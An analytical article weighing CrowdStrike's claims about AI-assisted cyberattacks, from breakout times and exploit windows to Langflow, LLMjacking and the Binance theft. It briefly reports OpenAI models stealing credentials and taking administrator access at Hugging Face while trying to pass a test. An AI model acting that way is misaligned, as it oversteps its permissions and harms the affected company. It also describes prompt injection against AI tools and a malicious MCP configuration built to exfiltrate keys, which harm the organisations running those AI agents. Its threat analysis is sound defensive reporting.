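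Including automated attacks complicates comparisons with earlier years. CrowdStrike reported about 4% more intrusions than the year before, while the previous edition had shown a 27% increase. If the company recounted the earlier year to include automated attacks, growth slowed. If it compared the new, broader count with the old one, interactive intrusions may even have fallen. CrowdStrike doesn't specify which it did, but attributes the plateau to attackers putting more time into complex campaigns. Either way, AI had not caused a sharp rise in the number of intrusions CrowdStrike saw by the end of June, though it could have made each one faster or more damaging.

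The company also found that AI agents triggered detection leads at 2.5 times the rate that people did. A lead is only activity for a threat hunter to check, and a customer's own AI agents could presumably trigger one. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) described the same figure as a growth rate, which is a different claim. Meyers said in the release that AI was "now embedded in modern adversary operations", but he did not estimate how many operations used it.

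On 2 December 2026, Kurtz estimated on CNBC's investment programme *Mad Money* that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. This figure comes from a paraphrase in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026), which does not define "AI-assisted" or give the underlying count.

The claim's meaning depends almost entirely on that definition. If a phishing email written with a chatbot qualifies, almost half could be an underestimate, since chatbots are cheap and widely available. If an agent had to carry out part of the break-in, almost half would be a very large rise from the handful of cases CrowdStrike had described in detail. The company must also have inferred AI's role in many cases. Kurtz was speaking to investors, and in the same interview he promoted the company's growth in subscription revenue.

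In his Fal.Con keynote in September, Kurtz had already gone further than Meyers. "Every [attacker is] now operating with nation-state capabilities," he said, according to *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026). Meyers's claims about agents concerned 26 groups. Kurtz also declared breakout time obsolete as a measure, but Meyers was still citing it that week.

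### React2Shell and the exploitation window

The August report also contains CrowdStrike's main evidence that attackers are exploiting flaws faster. Researchers often publish a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw, so that others can test their own systems, but attackers can copy it. Between January and June 2026, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed of flaws with a public proof of concept took place within 48 hours of the code's release.

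CrowdStrike illustrated the problem with React2Shell, a flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. The flaw let outsiders run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. The software's maintainers learned of it privately, then made it public and released patches on 3 December 2025. Working exploit code appeared the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). VAULT PANDA and another China-linked group, GENESIS PANDA, were attacking within 24 hours of the announcement. In the first four days, CrowdStrike's hunters followed up more than 800 leads at more than 80 victims. Some intruders installed remote-access tools for spying, while others used the servers to mine cryptocurrency.

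In this case the attackers quickly exploited a published flaw, which website owners could have patched on the day it became public. CrowdStrike's account contains no evidence that AI helped the two PANDA groups, and its analysts wrote that the pattern of rapid exploitation "predates the widespread integration of frontier AI into vulnerability research". React2Shell also dates from December, so it isn't among the cases behind the 88%.

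The 88% leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, which could be most of them, so it doesn't mean that a newly published flaw has an 88% chance of being attacked within two days. A six-month period also favours quick attacks, because an exploit that a researcher published in June and criminals first used in September would be missing from the figures. And CrowdStrike counted a share of exploitation, so a few flaws attacked hundreds of times might dominate the result.

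In November CrowdStrike updated the figure to 91%, with the fastest attack coming 35 minutes after publication, according to *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026). Cerrudo describes the 91% as a share of exploited vulnerabilities, whereas the 88% was a share of exploitation, so the three-point difference may reflect a change in what CrowdStrike counted.

A second case from the August report is more closely connected to AI, which allegedly helped a researcher find the flaw that the attackers used. The flaw, CopyFail, gives an intruder already on a Linux computer full control of it. The researcher published an exploit for it on 29 April 2026, when several major versions of Linux had no patch yet. Just over 20 hours later, CrowdStrike saw UMBRAL BISON, a group tied to Belarus, using a slightly altered copy of the exploit against a Ukrainian government body.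 About 94% of the CopyFail activity CrowdStrike detected in the first day was people testing the public code. AI also allegedly helped in the discovery of Fragnesia, another Linux flaw that attackers soon adopted. So AI may have contributed something new to these attacks, even though the attackers only copied it.

### Is AI adding anything besides speed?

Nicole wrote in September that the speed of attackers' tools, more than any new technique, was leaving defenders with less time. The article doesn't quote Meyers making that contrast, but it fits his examples, which were about pace and scale. CrowdStrike likewise wrote in its August report that what attackers do once inside a network remained largely unchanged.

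But "nothing new" can refer to flaws in one organisation's systems or to flaws in software that millions of people use. In the espionage campaign, Claude found flaws of the first kind, which were new to the victims, and wrote exploits for them. Penetration testers do this every week, because companies keep making familiar mistakes in setting up their servers. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software is much harder and more valuable, because an exploit for it works even against victims who have installed every available patch.

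By 2026, AI models had clearly become good at the harder task. On 7 April Anthropic revealed how well its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws, and many businesses began changing how they handle patches (Alspach, 2026, *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*). Meyers's quoted remarks from September don't mention Mythos or zero-days found by AI.

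Agents have also broken into a company without a criminal directing them. In his September keynote, Kurtz described how OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said they stole credentials and gained administrator access to several internal systems while trying to pass a test. The incident shows what agents can do, but it isn't evidence of how criminals use them.

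There is much less evidence of criminals using AI to find new flaws. CrowdStrike counted 42% more zero-days exploited before public disclosure in 2025 than in 2024, but it didn't attribute the rise to AI, and all of those attacks came before Anthropic revealed Mythos. Meyers wrote in January 2025 that Iran aimed to use language models for vulnerability research. His September interview and the React2Shell and CopyFail cases include no example of an attacker using such a model to find an unknown flaw.

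CrowdStrike could easily miss a zero-day attack whose flaw was found with a model, because it looks the same as one whose flaw was found by hand or bought. Speed is much easier to see because every command is timestamped. The known attacks therefore support the view that AI has mainly made intruders faster and let fewer people do more, but they are weak evidence that criminals aren't also using it to discover flaws.

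## AI systems as targets and AI in defence

When Representative Gimenez asked about attackers' use of AI at the September 2024 hearing, Meyers turned to the AI that ordinary organisations would soon run themselves. He expected many "very localized" systems, each working for one organisation, rather than a few models shared by the whole world. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, he warned that attackers could "leverage that AI workload" or poison the data used to train it. He called these "horizon threats" and gave no examples.

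An attacker who wants to use a company's AI system against it mostly needs access, as with any other server. Poisoning a model is harder, because the attacker has to slip misleading examples into the training data so that the finished model behaves wrongly. A poisoned fraud filter, for example, might ignore payments to one particular bank. CrowdStrike's announcements between August 2025 and August 2026 describe many attacks on or through AI systems, but none that poisoned training data.

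### Langflow and the tools for building agents

In August 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that several groups were exploiting flaws in tools used to build AI agents, but its press release didn't name any of the tools. In *Hackers Are Targeting AI Agents and ‘Weaponising’ GenAI*, Quinn (2025) names Langflow, a widely used program for assembling agents and connecting them to data. In April, CrowdStrike's researchers had found attackers exploiting a flaw in Langflow, CVE-2025-3248.

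The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. According to Recorded Future's *Langflow*, attackers did this by abusing decorators and default arguments, two parts of a function in the programming language Python. Python runs both as soon as it reads the function's definition, so the attacker's commands could run even if nobody used the function. The flaw affected versions before 1.3.0, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 5 May 2025.

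Once inside, the attackers copied password files, targeted the victims' cloud systems, and installed remote-access tools, ransomware and cryptocurrency-mining software, as intruders do with any badly protected server.

In the press release, Meyers said that "every AI agent is a superhuman identity: autonomous, fast, and deeply integrated" and that attackers were "treating these agents like infrastructure". The Langflow attacks fit the remark about infrastructure well, but they are weaker evidence that agents are superhuman identities, because the attackers took over the server where people build agents and could have done much the same damage if it had held no AI.

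According to OODA Loop's *Agentic AI Used to Conduct Ransomware Attack via Langflow*, the security firm Sysdig found that a group it calls JadePuffer later used the same flaw to break into an exposed Langflow server, which the group then used in a ransomware attack run by an AI agent.

### Why attackers want agents

Security staff use the word "identity" for anything that can log in, including a program. An AI agent that handles a company's invoices, for example, needs access to the company's email, its accounting system and its bank's payment service. An intruder who takes control of the agent gets all of that access. The intruder's activity is also hard to spot, because the agent is supposed to connect to all three systems, at any hour and at high speed. A clerk might question a request to pay a new supplier at three in the morning, but if the company lets the agent pay bills without approval,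 no person reviews the request before the money is sent.

An attacker may not have to break in, because agents read emails and documents that outsiders wrote, and a language model can treat instructions in that text as if they came from its owner. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. In February 2026 CrowdStrike reported that attackers had injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations, to make the tools generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. These cases support Meyers's description of agents better than Langflow does, since the attackers were exploiting what the AI tools could do. In its press release, CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of the organisations lost anything.

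"Every AI agent" is still too broad, because an agent that can only search a public product catalogue is a poor target. An agent's appeal to attackers depends on the permissions its owner gives it, and the owner can reduce them.

### Model access, LLMjacking and tampered packages

CrowdStrike used ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, to classify attacks for its August 2026 hunting report. Techniques for getting access to AI models made up 16% of the ATLAS techniques the company observed in the year to 30 June, according to SiliconANGLE. The figure is a share of AI-related techniques, not of all intrusions, and SiliconANGLE doesn't give the total number of observations.

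A CrowdStrike honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attackers, also captured an exploit carrying a malicious configuration for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. An MCP configuration file lists the tool servers an AI application should use. This one was built to read the environment variables of the program that started it and send configuration data to an outside web address. Developers often keep access keys in environment variables, so the attacker was probably looking for those. The capture shows that someone was trying this attack, but not whether it worked on a real company.

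The report's most detailed example is a case of LLMjacking, which means using stolen access to run an organisation's paid AI models. In May 2026 an attacker took over an identity in a victim's cloud account and gave it administrator privileges. The cloud provider required customers to submit a form describing their intended use before running its AI models, so the attacker submitted one. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's limits slowed them. CrowdStrike described the financial and operational impact as large-scale but didn't publish a figure.

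The form suggests that the victim may not have been using those models at all. If so, a company can suffer LLMjacking before it has adopted AI, because its cloud account lets an administrator switch the models on. Stolen access could also help attackers run larger campaigns with AI agents. CrowdStrike concluded in October that the main obstacle to such campaigns was the cost of using models, which an attacker avoids by using a victim's account.

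Other attackers targeted the software that developers use to build AI products. In June 2026 the North Korean group STARDUST CHOLLIMA inserted a malicious component into at least 131 packages of Mastra, a framework for AI applications. Developers who installed an affected package could receive the component with it. CrowdStrike's press release called the packages "poisoned", but this tampering with code is different from the poisoning of training data that Meyers described to Congress. Attackers also tamper with software in general. The criminal group ALTERED SPIDER compromised more than 300 software components in a single day.

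### The Binance theft

The most expensive case involving a company's own AI is not in CrowdStrike's data. On or about 29 October 2026, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. That is more than four times the $1.46 billion theft that CrowdStrike had, in February, called the largest ever reported. According to *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026), the FBI blamed North Korea and linked the theft to a hacking campaign known as TraderTraitor.

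Binance said the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools before stealing the money (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). Binance then rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected to the affected engineers (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026).

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert likewise said that Binance's own AI tools had become part of the attack. If so, the theft closely matches what Meyers told Congress in 2024, because the attackers turned an organisation's own AI system against it. It is less clear how much of the loss depended on the tool, since hackers who had already compromised an engineer's computer might have found another route to the money.

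### The argument for AI in defence

Meyers also recommends AI to defenders. In September 2024 he told Gimenez that it could help them "more quickly process information and analyze it", and he agreed that a country with better AI would be better protected. In CrowdStrike's August 2026 press release he said successful organisations would "use AI to defend at the speed of the adversary". His remarks and the company's reports suggest an argument like this:

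- **Premise 1:** Attackers now get from the first break-in to serious damage within minutes.
- **Premise 2:** People can't review security alerts at that pace.
- **Conclusion:** Detection has to use AI, alongside human threat hunters.

The strongest calls for defenders to adopt AI are not in Meyers's own words. *CrowdStrike stresses scaling AI for defense as adversaries weaponize new tools* (2025) describes an "urgent need for defenders to adopt AI at scale", but this is SiliconANGLE's summary of an interview with him. theCUBE Research's *Scanning the Adversary Landscape* (2025) likewise presents "leverage AI at scale" as its own view. Meyers's quoted remarks from that event do support the premise that AI helps attackers. He said an attacker "only needs to get lucky once", and that AI let attackers keep trying at a speed and scale that were hard to defend against. But his quoted advice was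 to harden login systems, cloud systems and the edges of networks, so that attackers have to work harder.

### Breakout times

The main evidence for the first premise is breakout time. CrowdStrike publishes the average every February for the previous calendar year. It fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022 (CrowdStrike, 2023). The averages for later years are in CrowdStrike (2024), CrowdStrike (2025) and the February 2026 press release.

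| Report | Year covered | Average | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2022 | 84 minutes | Not given in the press release |
| 2024 | 2023 | 62 minutes | 2 minutes 7 seconds |
| 2025 | 2024 | 48 minutes | 51 seconds |
| 2026 | 2025 | 29 minutes | 27 seconds |

The average in CrowdStrike's *2023 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2023) covers only intrusions by criminals, as do the later averages, so the table doesn't show whether spies got faster. The 79-minute average that Meyers gave in September 2023 came from the company's separate hunting report, so it doesn't belong in this series. CrowdStrike called the latest change a 65% increase in speed, equivalent to a 40% cut in time.

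AI can't be the only cause of the fall. The average dropped by 14 minutes in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of that November. It dropped by another 22 minutes in 2023, when CrowdStrike described state hackers and hacktivists as "experimenting" with generative AI and said most attacks had a human at the keyboard. So more than half of the 69-minute fall since 2021 came before CrowdStrike saw much use of AI. But the steepest proportional fall came in 2025, as more groups were adopting the tools, and AI may have contributed to it.

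CrowdStrike implied a stronger connection in its February 2026 press release, writing that the average fell "as AI accelerated attacks". Meyers gave a more ordinary explanation in CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026), saying that attackers were "wriggling in between the seams" of cloud systems, login systems and devices that nobody was monitoring. The article also mentions social engineering that gets attackers into powerful accounts sooner. With or without AI, an intruder who persuades a helpdesk to reset an administrator's password can log in to a second machine almost immediately.

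Better defence could also lower the average breakout time. An intruder who never reaches a second machine has no breakout time. If CrowdStrike's hunters got better at stopping intruders within an hour, many of the slow cases would drop out of the average, and it would fall even if no attacker had sped up. This probably doesn't explain the whole change, especially since the fastest recorded time fell too, but it makes the average a poor measure of how much faster a typical criminal has become.

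Breakout time also misses some of the fastest thefts. In a 2026 incident, the criminal group SNARKY SPIDER went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group was after data in online business applications, where an intruder may never need to move between machines.

The first premise is sound for a growing number of attacks. The argument for AI in defence doesn't depend on whether AI sped up attackers, because a defender has the same few minutes to respond either way.

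### Alerts and the people who read them

CrowdStrike's hunting team identifies more than 14 million detection leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, according to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals. That is about one notification for every 140,000 leads. At ten seconds per lead, reading them all would take nearly 5,000 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

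Customers' own AI adds to defenders' work. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2026 that growing activity by AI agents makes it harder to tell malicious behaviour from expected behaviour. CyberScoop paraphrases Meyers as saying that defenders face burnout and stress, which can lead to mistakes. So software has to do most of the sorting between malicious and expected behaviour.

It is less clear that the software has to be a new kind of AI. In his prepared statement for the September 2024 hearing, Meyers described CrowdStrike's platform as "AI-powered", and security products have long used fixed rules and older forms of machine learning to discard harmless events. If "AI" includes those methods, almost everyone already accepts the conclusion. A stronger version would have AI agents investigate alerts and cut off intruders without waiting for a person. Supporting that version would require evidence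 that such agents contain intruders faster without often blocking legitimate work.

The best test would give the same intrusions to similar security teams, some with AI and some without, and measure containment time and false alarms. CrowdStrike's figures on leads and breakout times describe the problem, so they can't show how well AI solves it. After the theft, Binance said it was increasing its investment in AI-enabled detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, but this only shows that Binance expects the technology to help.

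Slow reading of alerts may not be the main problem for many victims either. Dark Reading's *Attacker Breakout Time Shrinks Again, Underscoring Need for Automation* (2023) reports that the incident response firm Mandiant found intruders went undetected for 16 days in 2022, a record low. Reading an alert ten minutes sooner makes little difference to a company that has missed the intruder for two weeks. AI would help that company more by finding activity that produced no alert.

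### The July 2024 outage

CrowdStrike sells AI detection, so Meyers is recommending his employer's product. A more specific objection is that a fast security system can do a lot of damage by mistake, as CrowdStrike's July 2024 outage showed.

The faulty update contained instructions for detecting new threats that relied on 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's automated checks missed the mismatch. Sensors failed when they tried to read the missing input, and because the sensor runs in the kernel, the whole computer crashed. Meyers compared the error to moving a chess piece to a square that isn't on the board.

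The mistake spread widely because CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once. The first repair was slow because someone had to restart each computer and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair on 22 July, and about 99% of Windows sensors were working again by 29 July. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

Meyers testified that AI did not decide to release the update, which was part of a routine process. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, later asked in writing for specifics on how much CrowdStrike relied on AI or automation to update its products. The full reply was "The July 19 incident was not caused by AI," which didn't answer the question about automation.

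The outage is evidence that a trusted system can spread a mistake faster than people can stop it. Although it doesn't show that AI makes bad security decisions, an AI system with the power to disconnect machines or disable accounts could spread mistakes in the same way. CrowdStrike now tests these updates internally and releases them in stages, and customers can choose to receive them early, later or not at all. These changes lower the risk of crashing every machine but delay protection for some. Meyers told the committee that customers who wait won't have the latest threat information.

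Companies face a similar trade-off with AI that acts on its own. An employee loses an hour if it wrongly disconnects one laptop, but patients may be at risk if it wrongly disconnects a hospital's records system, so the hospital will probably want a person to approve that step. Attackers value such systems most, though, so waiting for approval would slow the response where speed matters most.

A defensive AI agent with those powers would also be a "superhuman identity" in Meyers's sense, and would be valuable to hijack. Attackers already target security software. Meyers told the committee that SCATTERED SPIDER regularly tries to gain control of the kernel to switch off security tools.

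### Meyers's other recommendations

In January 2025, four months after that hearing, Meyers gave Congress a list of recommendations that didn't mention AI. The products he recommended may well contain AI, so the omission doesn't show that he doubted its value. He singled out identity security as a way to achieve a "radical reduction in threats", because compromised identities were at the core of most of the activity CrowdStrike had seen.

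This advice reduces the need for speed. If a stolen password doesn't let an intruder in, defenders don't have to rush to stop a breakout. Likewise, if an AI agent can read invoices but can't pay them, they don't have to rush to stop it from making a payment.

In the same list, he called for far more police operations against criminal infrastructure. In September 2026, he similarly told Nicole's outlet that defenders need to "raise the cost of doing business" for attackers. His example was Sality, a network of hijacked computers that CrowdStrike had just helped law enforcement disrupt. The network had been running for 23 years, and the effort against it had taken a decade.
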